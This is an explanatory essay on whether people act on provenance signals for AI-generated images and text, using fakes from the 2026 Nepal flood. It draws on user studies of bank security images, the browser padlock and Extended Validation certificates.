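# Do ordinary people act on provenance signals for AI-generated content?

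## What provenance signals are and what they ask of a reader

A provenance signal is any mark that shows a person or a machine how content was made or where it came from. Signals for images, video, sound and text range from data inside a file to a visible notice on a post. AI companies, camera makers, newsrooms and social media platforms use them because AI generators now make pictures that viewers can hardly tell from photographs. European Union law has also required some signals since August 2026. Engineers can judge a signal by whether it survives handling and whether anyone can forge it. Its value to ordinary users depends on what they do when they see it and what they do when they see no signal.

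On 26 August 2026, flash floods and mudslides struck Nepal and killed at least 616 people, as Borkotoky reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026). Someone scrolling through Facebook the next day might have seen two pictures of a town in a valley, presented as before and after the flood. The caption, about watching the disaster from far away, included the words "I can't believe what I'm seeing is real." OpenAI's image tools had generated both pictures. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a fact-check by Nicholas for the Australian news agency AAP, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had put an "AI content" label on the post, and that dozens of other accounts had republished the images. For Lead Stories' *FAKE Before And After Images Of Nepal Flood Damage* (2026), a fact-checker uploaded the pair to OpenAI's public checking tool,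 then each half separately, and the tool detected an invisible watermark all three times.

### The signals an image can carry

The simplest provenance signal is plain metadata, which consists of text fields inside the file, in formats such as EXIF and IPTC, where a camera writes the time of the shot or an AI generator writes its own name. Anyone can read these fields with free software, and can also rewrite them, because nothing ties the text to the picture. Ordinary handling destroys them too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the things that lose or break metadata. A screenshot loses it because it is a new file that doesn't copy the original's metadata.

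Content Credentials are signed metadata that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to C2PA's explainer, a camera, editing program or AI generator writes statements about when the file originated, which tool was used, what edits were made and whether AI was involved. The same software computes a hash of the content, a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel changes. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Later, a viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, recomputes the hash to check that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed, and looks for the signer on a list of accepted signers.

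All this makes tampering evident but does not prevent removal, and a screenshot or a file conversion loses Content Credentials as easily as plain metadata. If a photographer crops a signed picture in a program that does not support the standard, the credential may stay in the file while the hash no longer matches, so the picture fails the check even though the photographer did not mean to deceive anyone. C2PA expects in its design guidance that this will happen often until more software supports the standard. Readers need an app or website that supports Content Credentials to read them, and the guidance recommends that it show a small icon that opens further layers of detail.

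An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI also adds to its images, makes slight changes across the picture as it is generated, which people cannot see but a detector can find. The watermark often survives a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression can remove it, and it carries far less information than a credential. Under C2PA's standard, a watermark can hold an identifier that software can use to find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere if the original is lost from the file. Reading the watermark requires the right company's software. Lead Stories explains that OpenAI's tool finds it in images from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini finds it in images from Google. A worried reader therefore has to guess which company's generator made the picture, save the picture and upload it, one file at a time in OpenAI's case.

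A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. OpenAI, which marks ChatGPT's text in the EU, describes the method on its help pages. At each step, a language model assigns a likelihood to every possible next word or piece of a word. The watermarking system prepares several adjusted versions of those likelihoods, each favouring different words, that average out to the original. A secret key determines which version is used. A detector with the same key then tests whether a passage contains the favoured words more often than chance would produce. Before OpenAI strengthened the mark for weak languages, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake caught 69.0% of marked passages in Spanish, its best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, its worst. Translation or thorough paraphrase can erase the pattern. OpenAI opens the text detector only to approved organisations such as research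 institutions, so someone who receives a suspicious message cannot run the test.

The AI label is the only one of these signals that a person can read without a tool. The creator of a post can add it, or the platform can, usually after its software has found a hidden signal. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Drowning in AI Slop* and found labels from both sources on all four. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. The label is part of the platform's page, not the file, so it is lost when someone downloads a picture and reposts it. The new copy gets a label only if the poster discloses that the picture is AI-generated or if a hidden signal has survived, and platforms strip most hidden signals on upload. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own labels into the files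 that users downloaded. Dozens of accounts republished the Nepal pictures, and each new copy needed its own label.

### "Made with AI", "from this source" and "true"

A reader can treat a provenance signal as settling any of three claims: that AI made the picture, that it comes from a particular source, or that what it shows really happened. The posts about the Nepal flood included nearly every combination of these claims being true or false.

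A video on X showed people scrambling out of the earth, supposedly in a flood rescue. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Nepal Flood Rescue Of People Trapped In Mud* (2026) traced it to a mine collapse in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Reuters had published in 2023. No AI was involved, so even a perfect AI detector would have found nothing, and a viewer reassured by that result would have been deceived. Nicholas also found a clip of a 2021 landslide in Japan being passed off as the Nepal disaster on Facebook, with more than 360,000 views, and a genuine video of the Nepal landslide with a caption falsely blaming HAARP, a research facility in Alaska. Full Fact's *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) describes a fake image of something close to a real event. The AI-made picture, shared thousands of times, showed a house that had withstood the flood, and a very similar house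 really had withstood it.

"Made with AI" is also vague. C2PA objects to the phrase in its design guidance because it doesn't specify whether AI produced the whole picture or edited a small part of it. OpenAI says its own marks have a similar limit, since finding one shows that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file but not how much the tool changed.

"From this source" needs similar care. In C2PA's scheme, the signing key belongs to the software or hardware that did the work, and the core standard leaves out the identity of people and organisations, which optional extensions can add. A credential without these extensions may therefore show that a certain camera model or image generator produced a file, but not who used it. When C2PA calls a credential "trusted", it means that the signer is on an accepted list, though most people would take it to mean that the signer is honest. C2PA states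 that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true. Paquin, a member of its technical working group, compares Content Credentials to the label in a garment and argues that "AI or not" matters less than where a file came from, who made it and how they changed it. The file's origin is what matters for the mine video, because a surviving credential from 2023 would have exposed the false caption to anyone who opened it.

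### From a signal to a protected reader

A signal can protect the person looking at the flood pictures only if it is present on her copy and she notices, understands, believes, and acts on it. Each of these steps can fail on its own.

A repost may have lost its label, and a reader may overlook a small tag beside a picture of a flooded town. If she does notice it, she may read "AI content" as "somebody sharpened this photo", or as a verdict on whether the flood happened. She may also understand the label but not believe it, and readers sometimes have grounds for doubt. Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, when the people who posted them said they were not. A reader who believes the label might decline to share the pictures, look for a news agency's photographs, or give the images no weight. The right action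 is less obvious here than it would be with a scam, because the flood was real and the caption asked people to pray for Nepal. A reader who believed the pictures and gave money to a relief fund was still responding to a real disaster.

Each step depends on the one before, so losses compound. If, purely for illustration, four in five cases got through each step, only about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When a study shows participants a label and asks what they make of it, the label is already present and participants have little left to do to notice it, so the results describe only the later steps. The same five steps apply to a padlock in a browser or a warning about a fraudulent email.

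Some signals also require people to react when an expected signal is missing. Nothing on the screen prompts them to, so they have to remember what belongs there, notice that it is absent, and judge what the absence means. That depends on how common the signal is. If 2% of genuine news photographs carried Content Credentials and no fakes did, credentials would be missing from all the fakes and 98% of the genuine photographs, so their absence would be almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% of genuine photographs carried them and still no fakes did, absence would be twenty times as common among fakes, and a reader would have good reason to check. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that signing is optional and that the group does not want unsigned content to become second-class. OpenAI likewise warns that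 its tool may find no signal in a file its own models produced, for example because the file predates the marks or because an upload stripped them.

A missing AI label should reassure a viewer only if platforms label nearly everything that AI makes. If they label only some of it, viewers may still see the unlabelled rest as more real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. C2PA's design guidance warns developers about this but calls it the implied truth effect, a closely related effect in which unlabelled claims seem truer because others carry labels.

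### Indicators and warnings

Designers of security signs distinguish passive indicators, which a user can ignore, from active warnings, which she cannot. A passive indicator appears beside the thing it describes, like the nutrition table on a cereal box. An active warning interrupts the user until she makes a choice, as when a banking app halts a payment to an unfamiliar account until the customer presses "cancel" or "continue". Signs also differ in their message. A positive indicator shows that something is in order, like the inspection certificate on the wall of a lift, while a negative indicator shows that something is wrong, like an "out of order" notice on the lift door.

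The icon for Content Credentials is passive and positive, and C2PA wants it to be unobtrusive. When a credential fails a check, C2PA's guidance calls for negative signs, such as a yellow or red warning mark. For the worst failures, including tampering, it recommends that an app either show a short error message or hide the credential. If the app hides it, a viewer sees the same screen for a tampered picture as for one that never had a credential.

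A forger can defeat a positive indicator by leaving it off, so the defence depends on people noticing that it is missing. No design fully removes this weakness. Negative indicators require less of the viewer, but somebody has to detect the problem first. AI labels fit neither type well. They describe how a picture was made, which is not a fault in itself, but a viewer may read one as an accusation. Nearly all AI labels are passive.

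### Why web security is a useful comparison

Web browsers have relied on signs of this kind for decades, and researchers have measured what users do with them. Content Credentials use X.509 certificates, which also underlie secure web connections (C2PA, 2025). These connections use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic but is no evidence that a site is honest. In both systems, a certificate authority checks an applicant and vouches for a key, and software consults a list of authorities or signers that it accepts. Paquin expects forgers who cannot break the cryptography to mislead people with lookalike credentials, much as fraudsters register web addresses one letter away from a bank's. One difference is that a web certificate confirms control of a domain name, whereas C2PA expects requirements for signers to vary by setting.

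The comparison with web security is limited mainly by the difference in what users stand to lose. Someone who types a password into a fake banking site may soon find the account empty. Someone who believes a fake flood picture usually loses nothing she can see and may never learn that she was wrong, so she has little reason to look for signs and little chance to learn from missing them. Findings that people overlook security signs therefore apply to provenance signals more safely than findings that people heed them. If people overlooked a sign when their own money was at stake, there is little reason to expect more of them in a news feed, but a warning that worked because they feared for their savings could easily fail there. One difference does favor provenance signals. A security sign distracts someone who came to a banking site to pay a bill, whereas someone looking at a flood picture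 is at least already looking at the thing the signal describes.

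## Bank customers who logged in after the security signs were removed

In the mid-2000s, after a US regulator asked financial institutions to strengthen their logins, several companies introduced a picture to help customers recognize fake sites. Customers of Bank of America or the investment firm Vanguard chose a picture, such as a sailing boat, when they set up their accounts. From then on, after they entered their username, the next page showed that picture above the password box. A fraudster copying the site would not know which picture a customer had chosen, so customers were supposed to stop if theirs was missing. The picture, which researchers call a site-authentication image, protects only customers who check for it. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether customers did.

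### Three clues that something was wrong

The researchers put up flyers around Harvard University offering $25 to "help make online banking better" and recruited 67 regular online customers of one bank. Each participant sat alone at a laptop in a classroom and did five small tasks on the bank's website, such as looking up the date of the last statement. Nineteen played a doctor and used a test account. Another 20 did the same, but their instructions had an extra paragraph about the doctor wanting to protect his password, a kind of hint psychologists call priming. The remaining 28 used their own accounts and were not told that the study was about security.

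The first two tasks ran normally. During the other three, software on the laptop made the connection look insecure, although it was still secure. In the third task, the browser showed no "https" in the address and no lock icon. In the fourth, those signs were still missing, and a notice had replaced the customer's picture. The notice said the bank was upgrading its "award winning" image feature and that customers should contact customer service if the picture did not return within 24 hours. In the fifth, a full-page warning from Internet Explorer 7 replaced the password page. It said a certificate problem might mean someone was trying to intercept the customer's data, and it recommended closing the page.

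The table shows how many people entered their password at each step, out of those whose behaviour the researchers could verify.

| What changed | Role-playing | Role-playing, primed | Own account | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS signs missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture replaced by a notice | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

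No one mentioned the missing HTTPS signs when asked on the task sheet about difficulties. Ignorance can't fully explain this, because three participants later mentioned those signs when explaining how they had reacted to a different clue. Both people who stopped at the missing picture gave it as their reason. At the last step, the researchers excluded three own-account customers who reported entering a password when the software had recorded none. Counting all three as having held back would lower the share of own-account customers who went past the warning from 36% to 32% (8 of 25).

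Priming did not make role-players more cautious. The primed group went past the warning slightly more often than the unprimed group, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the researchers wondered whether one extra paragraph was too subtle. Schechter and colleagues also scored each participant by the number of clues they passed before first refusing. By that measure, customers who risked their own accounts were more cautious than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037), but not significantly more cautious than the unprimed role-players alone (p = 0.184).

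Most of that extra caution appeared at the warning page, which 36% of own-account customers ignored, compared with 63% of role-players. Experiments that ask people to play a role may therefore understate how well a warning works when the danger is real. Role-playing explains little of the picture's failure, though, because only 2 of the 25 customers using their own accounts stopped when it was missing, compared with none of the 35 role-players.

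### Why a missing sign is hard to notice

A person can see an object that is present, but to notice that one is missing, she has to infer that she would have seen it if it had been there. People find a Q among Os more quickly than an O among Qs, because the Q has an extra stroke and the O can be picked out only by lacking one. *Stage 2 Registered Report: Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* (Mazor, Moran and Fleming, 2021) describes six online experiments in which participants saw a shape for a twentieth of a second and said which of two had appeared. They were slower and less confident when the right answer was a shape that lacked a feature. The results went against the researchers' broader theory, that the mind treats absence as a default until evidence overturns it. Participants also knew exactly what to look for, whereas a bank customer looking for a statement date has to remember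 to check for the security sign.

A customer who notices that the picture is missing can usually think of an innocent reason for it. *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored*, a 2007 blog post, suggested that most people would assume they were on a different login page that lacked the feature, and pointed out that PayPal had several login pages, all different. In the experiment, the maintenance notice gave customers such a reason. The researchers recorded whether customers entered their passwords, not what they noticed, so their figures don't show how many missed the change and how many read the notice and believed it. In a real attack, both groups would have given away their passwords, and the attacker could easily have written the same notice.

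Schechter and colleagues excluded eleven of the bank's customers who did not know about the picture feature or had never used it. They were roughly one in eight of the customers who came forward. A missing picture would not have warned them, so excluding them makes the picture look more effective than it was.

Customers who did use the feature could trust it too much. An attacker who relays messages between the customer and the real bank can fetch the customer's picture and display it, yet Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine. One participant said he had ignored the browser's warning because the correct picture appeared afterwards.

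### Was it the laboratory?

Andrew Patrick argued in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007) that the experiment overstated how often people ignore these signs in real life. Students made up 91% of the participants. Three would-be participants had refused to sign the consent form because of concerns about their banking data, and five more said they had forgotten their login details, which Patrick suspected was sometimes a polite excuse. The most careful people may have left before the test began. Those who stayed were in a university classroom with a formal list of tasks, and they could complete a task only by logging in. The signs of danger also increased gradually, so each new risk was only a little larger than one the participant had already accepted.

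A colleague of Dhamija's replied beneath the commentary that people who dislike being watched while using their bank account don't necessarily check for security signs. Even if all eight had joined the own-account group and refused to log in without their picture, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have logged in.

The classroom setting is harder to dismiss. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), from the LERSSE research group at the University of British Columbia, reports that participants in one of the group's own security studies behaved quite differently from how they said they would in everyday life, and attributed the difference to the safety of the laboratory. Schechter and colleagues accept that a university room may have made people feel safe. They add that the setting could also have made participants more cautious than usual, since some may have guessed that the study was about security,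 and a customer at home with a bill due has more reason to continue. Patrick himself expected limited success from any technique that requires users to notice a difference.

Because the clues came in a fixed order, the difference between the 97% who logged in when the picture was missing and the 53% who did so at the warning doesn't show how much better warnings work. Everyone who saw the warning had already met two milder clues, which may have made them suspicious or got them used to carrying on. The researchers say that their design can't rank the clues.

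### Later tests outside the laboratory

In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer repeated the missing-picture test in 2013 with people at their own computers. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to try out what looked like a new bank's website. Most of the 482 who finished logged in five times over at least five days, and every login page told them not to enter a password if they did not recognise their picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture. Overall, 73% entered their password, and so did 30 of 40 (75%) in the group whose login page was closest to a real bank's.

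That is better than in 2007, when 92% of own-account customers logged in, but the two results are compatible. The earlier group had only 25 customers, so its 8% refusal rate is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 26%. The later result may also overstate how cautious people were, because some participants emailed to ask whether they should log in and the researchers advised them to wait. On the other hand, the accounts were fictitious, which may have made participants less cautious. One wrote that he or she would never have gone ahead with a real account.

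Lee and Bauer also tested eleven variations. Doubling the pay, warning participants about attacks on banks and enlarging the picture made no significant difference. A blinking picture cut the share who logged in to 57%, a barely significant result (p = 0.044). One such result among eleven comparisons could well be due to chance, and a version that combined blinking with two other features did no better than the ordinary picture.

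In the exit survey, 92.5% of the ordinary group said they looked at the picture before entering their password. If that was true of the last login, at least two-thirds of the group saw the maintenance image and logged in anyway. People may overstate their caution in surveys, but the answers suggest that many noticed the picture was missing and accepted the explanation.

*Forcing Johnny to Login Safely* (Herzberg and Margulies, 2011) reports the most encouraging result. Around 400 computer science students at Bar-Ilan University submitted coursework through a website for several semesters, and the researchers occasionally sent them to a fake login page. Students who had to click their own picture before the real site would let them type a password detected about 60% of the fakes, compared with 20% for students with no such sign. Students who reached the site through a special bookmark and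 picked their picture out of four detected 82%.

These students had unusual reasons to be alert, since they knew attacks would come and could earn bonus marks for spotting them. The researchers also removed from the results the 26% who had made no effort in the first two semesters. The bonus marks can't explain the whole gap, because students without a picture could earn them too. People can evidently learn to react to a missing sign when they expect attacks and the sign is part of a routine they have practised many times. The click had little effect without the rewards. In Lee and Bauer's version, 29 of 39 people (74%) still logged in.

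Kelley and Bertenthal, in *Real-World Decision Making* (2016), dispute the claim that users ignore security signs. They showed 173 people simulated login pages and asked them to click "login" if a page was safe and "back" if it was not, with a bonus for speed and accuracy. Participants logged in to 84% of the pages with HTTPS and 61% of those without it. They accepted 85% of genuine sites and 65% of spoofed ones, whose web addresses were slightly wrong. The researchers also tracked how far the mouse strayed from a straight line to the button, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. On spoofed sites, it strayed further for people who answered wrongly than for those who answered correctly, which suggests hesitation more than blind clicking.

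So people do use these signs when asked to judge whether a page is safe, but being asked also reminds them to look, which is the hardest part. Even with that reminder, they accepted three in five pages that had no encryption, and participants with more technical knowledge did no better on those pages. The penalties probably inflated that figure. The penalty was 20 seconds for rejecting a safe page and 10 for accepting an unsafe one, so logging in minimized the expected penalty whenever a page had more than a one-in-three chance of being safe. A lock icon also made people more likely to accept a spoofed site.

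By 2015 banks were dropping their pictures because fraudsters had learned to copy them, according to Consumerist's *Banks Ditching Online Security Images Some Experts Call "Worse Than Useless"* (2015). Google's browser team cited the 2007 experiment in Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* when it proposed to mark insecure pages openly instead of relying on users to notice a missing sign. A weak sign may still be worth using if it is cheap, and a reader of Patrick's commentary observed that an 8% cut in losses could be a bargain. But such a sign can also do harm, as it did when one participant trusted his picture over the browser's warning.

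### A missing credential is easier to excuse

Content Credentials would depend on the same response if viewers had to spot fakes by noticing a missing credential. The bank customers had chosen their own picture and saw it in the same place at every login, and the bank had repeatedly told them never to log in without it. Someone scrolling past pictures of the Nepal flood has had none of that preparation. An attacker also had to invent a reason for the missing bank picture, whereas a missing credential usually has an innocent one, such as an upload that stripped it. A scheme that protects viewers only when they notice a missing credential therefore relies on the weakest response in these experiments, and its viewers have less reason to respond than the bank customers did.

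## The browser padlock and the verified company name, and why Chrome dropped them

When Schechter and colleagues hid the browser's lock icon and the letters "https" from 63 bank customers in 2007, all of them logged in anyway. Chrome kept its lock until 2023. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), the icon dates from Netscape's browser in the 1990s, when encrypted pages were so rare that Internet Explorer at one point showed an alert when a user reached one. The lock meant only that nobody else on the network could read or alter data sent between the browser and the domain in the address bar, not that the domain's owner was honest.

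### A lock that people saw and misread

*Gathering evidence* (Whalen and Inkpen, 2005) tracked people's eyes as they used websites in a small laboratory study. Participants commonly looked at the padlock but almost never clicked on it for details, and they stopped looking for security information once they had signed in.

Ten years later, Google's browser team surveyed 1,329 Chrome users for *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues). Just after a user opened a website, a browser extension offered a short questionnaire about the symbol beside the address. Of the 733 people asked about the green lock, nearly all mentioned security in some form and 40% mentioned the connection, but only about 3% wrote that the lock vouched for the site itself. Of the 596 people asked about the white page symbol, which Chrome then showed for unencrypted connections, only 21% said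 that it meant a lack of security, and 1.5% thought it meant the page was secure.

Nine in ten of these volunteers were men, and many had heard about the survey from technology news sites, so the researchers treated the results as an upper limit on what Chrome users in general understood. They then tested 40 candidate icons, eight shapes in five colours, and none clearly won. The team kept the green lock for Chrome's 2016 redesign, partly because users had already learned to look for it.

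In 2021 Google's researchers asked about the lock's meaning in a different way and got a much worse result. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, gave 1,880 American Chrome users a list of possible meanings and let them tick as many as they liked. The most popular, "the website is secure", was ticked by 74%, and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% ticked the secure connection and nothing else, a figure Google quoted when it retired the lock.

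The 11% figure understates what people knew. In the same survey, 70% ticked the secure connection, but most of them also ticked something else. Felt and colleagues had accepted "safe to enter data" as correct when people seemed to mean that nobody could intercept it, whereas the later survey counted a similar option as a misreading. Felt and colleagues also used an open question, which didn't prompt people to say what else they thought the lock guaranteed. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Many people connected the lock with encryption and also believed it meant the site was honest, while 30% in the later survey chose only wrong meanings.

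The misreading affected how people judged a site. Before asking what the lock meant, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed all participants a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop and asked how trustworthy and secure it seemed. Among participants who mentioned the lock in their reasons, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

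The survey also gives some evidence that people react to a missing lock. With the lock in place, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50% without it. About a quarter of the people who saw no lock mentioned that it was missing, and only 17% of them would have continued, compared with 61% of the rest. This is a far stronger reaction than in the bank experiment, where nobody stopped. But the survey question prompted people to look, though most still didn't mention the missing lock, and they had nothing to lose by abandoning an imaginary order.

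### Phishing sites with the same lock

For years the misreading did limited damage, because few fraudsters bothered to get a certificate. Malwarebytes' *Chrome casts away the padlock* (2021) describes certificates as expensive to buy and install, and the technical work as too hard for most non-expert site owners. Certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt then made certificates cheap or free and automated the process. An ordinary certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain, so a fraudster who registers a lookalike of a bank's address can get one. The browser then shows a lock, which correctly indicates that the victim's connection to the fraudster's site is encrypted.

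By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the Chromium Blog. The FBI had already warned the public in 2019: "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon" (quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

It is harder to show that the lock made phishing more successful. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested this on 266 IT staff at a university in March 2018 (*The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*). With the university's cooperation, they sent an email half an hour after the end of the working day, so that colleagues could not warn one another. The email told recipients that someone might have compromised their device, and that they would lose access to the campus network unless they logged in and confirmed they owned it. Half the recipients got an HTTP link and half an HTTPS link to a copy of the university's login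 page at illinois-abuse.com. The researchers discarded the data of 19 people who seemed to be playing with the site or to have realized it was fake.

| Stage | HTTP | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked, out of those who opened the email | 45 of 75 (60%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Entered a password, out of those who clicked | 25 of 45 (56%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Entered a password, out of everyone sent the email | 25 of 122 (20%) | 32 of 125 (26%) |

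Rates were higher under HTTPS at both stages, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.17 for clicks and p = 0.31 for passwords). The last row is the fairest comparison because it includes everyone the researchers assigned to each group. Because the numbers are so small, that comparison is compatible with anything from about 5 percentage points fewer victims under HTTPS to about 16 more. People also clicked before they had seen a lock, so any real effect on clicks would have to come from the letters "https" in the link.

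Since January 2017, Chrome had shown the words "Not secure" beside the address of any unencrypted page that asked for a password. Anyone in the HTTP group using up-to-date Chrome would have had this warning on the screen, yet over half of the group's visitors, across all browsers, entered a password. The trial suggests that people who believe an urgent email pay little attention to the address bar, whichever sign it shows.

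### A vetted company name in the address bar

To counter fraudsters who had valid certificates, certificate authorities and browser makers introduced the Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which companies could pay extra for from 2007. The authority checked that the applicant was a genuine legal entity with a physical existence (The Register, *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*, 2019). Browsers then displayed the company's legal name and country beside the web address, such as "PayPal, Inc. [US]". The checks could take weeks and were meant to stop a fraudster from getting a certificate in PayPal's name.

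The verified company name is the closest web precedent for a Content Credential that names the person or organisation behind a photograph. Both depend on people noticing when the name is missing. For example, a fake PayPal page with an ordinary certificate still had the padlock and lacked only the company name.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google tested whether removing the company name changed people's behavior. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users and kept showing it to another 1%. Each group contained millions of people, who used the web as normal. When users in the first group visited a site with an EV certificate, they saw only a lock. If the name had been reassuring people, users who didn't see it should have left sooner, submitted fewer forms or hesitated to enter their card details.

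| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects on some behaviours. For form submissions, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37. Clicking the lock or the company name opens an information panel, and people who could see the name opened it about twelve times as often as people who could not. They rarely did anything in the panel, so they may have opened it out of curiosity or clicked the larger target by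 accident.

The results for individual sites were slightly less clear. Of the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, five received significantly fewer visits per user when Chrome hid the company name (at the 5% level). About one such result would be expected by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference remained significant for only one site, which received 14.3 visits per user with the name hidden and 18.6 with it shown. These counts were not adjusted for how much each group browsed overall, so a difference in browsing habits could have affected several sites at once.

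The experiment differed from a real attack in ways that probably made people less likely to react. They were on genuine sites, often ones they knew, and saw the correct address. Thompson and colleagues accept that a missing name might prompt someone to look more closely at an address that was obviously wrong. The name also disappeared from every site at once, rather than from a single site as it would in an attack, so a user who noticed could reasonably conclude that Chrome had changed its design. The experiment therefore shows that hardly anyone relied on the name in everyday browsing, but a few careful people might still have caught a fake.

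A fraudster could also obtain a misleading name. One security researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm and got an EV certificate for it. Another got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Thompson and colleagues tested a similar trick by showing 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had the right country code beside the company's name, some had none, and others had the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of the people shown any one version mentioned that the country looked odd. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

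Most participants based their trust on the page itself. They wrote that they knew the company, that the page looked simple or that the design seemed right, and some mentioned the lock. At most 2% of participants in any version gave the verified name as a reason. Accurate names could also be unhelpful, because a company's legal name often differs from the brand that customers know. The budgeting site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc." A photograph signed in the name of a newspaper's parent company would confuse readers in the same way.

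Google announced in August 2019 that Chrome 77 would move the verified company name into the information panel. Firefox followed with version 70, and Safari had dropped the name a year earlier, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also said when explaining the change that the name took up space and could be confusing. Google's own researchers had run the experiment, and Chromium openly said that the name conflicted with Google's plans for a neutral address bar. It acknowledged that no single study had proved the name useless or beyond improvement.

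### Was the display at fault?

Certificate sellers and others who wanted to keep the company name objected that browsers had displayed it badly and that nobody had taught the public what it meant. They had a point about the display. Princeton CITP's *Web Browser Security User Interfaces* (2011) found that Android's browser showed the same lock for ordinary and EV certificates, that the green colouring in Apple's mobile browser was hard to see, and that Windows phones hid the address bar when the user turned the phone sideways. Someone used to seeing the name on a desktop computer would have found it missing from the same bank's site on a phone, even though the site was genuine.

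A better design can also attract more attention. In *Exploring User Reactions to Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where 28 people looked while using websites. None noticed Firefox's EV display, but about half noticed a version the researchers had designed, and most were willing to use it once they knew what it was for.

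But as Thompson and colleagues point out in reply, few of the people who noticed the new design used it to decide whether to trust a site. They also cite an earlier experiment by Jackson and colleagues, in which 27 people tried to identify fake sites in Internet Explorer 7. EV did not help them, even after instruction in how it worked. Other researchers told people to look at the address bar and found that this improved their judgement only modestly, because people who looked at a deceptive address often failed to see what was wrong with it.

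Thompson and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to improve how browsers display web addresses. They showed 1,180 people a Google login page whose address began with "accounts.google.com" but belonged to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. None of the seven layouts, which gave the real domain different degrees of prominence, significantly changed how willing people were to log in. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google.

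The objection is partly right, since nobody has tested a clear, consistent display on a public that had learned to use it. But researchers who tried to improve either the display or the teaching got only small gains. The scheme would have needed both to work at once, on every device, and certificate authorities to stop issuing certificates with misleading company names.

Entrust sells EV certificates, and its *Value of EV certificates* (2019) noted that the certificates had not changed and that users could still find the company name by clicking the lock. But in the group that saw only a lock, people opened the information panel on about one page visit in 5,000, and fewer than one user in 200 opened it at all in two weeks. If readers click the Content Credentials icon as rarely as Chrome users clicked the lock, almost none of them will see a signer's name that appears only after a click.

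### Silence for encrypted pages and a notice for the rest

While it was playing down the signs of safety, Google was adding signs of danger. The Google Security Blog (2015) set out a plan to reduce the address-bar icon to two states, secure and not secure. VentureBeat's *Chrome will remove Secure label on HTTPS sites in September* (2018) gives the steps that followed:

| Date | Change in Chrome |
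|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that collect passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | The same notice when a user enters any data on an unencrypted page, and on all such pages in private browsing |
| July 2018 | The same notice on every unencrypted page |
| September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from encrypted pages |

Google explained its reasoning in Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018), writing that "Users should expect that the web is safe by default" and that they would be warned when something was wrong. VentureBeat's reporter thought the decision was odd and said he liked to see the green "Secure" before logging in. His preference is understandable, but the word was just as reassuring on a phishing site.

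Chrome 117 completed the change in September 2023 by replacing the lock with a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders that people associate with settings. On iPhones, where tapping the lock did nothing, Google planned to remove it without a replacement. Firefox still showed a padlock when The SSL Store's *Which Browsers Still Use the Security Padlock Icon?* compared browsers.

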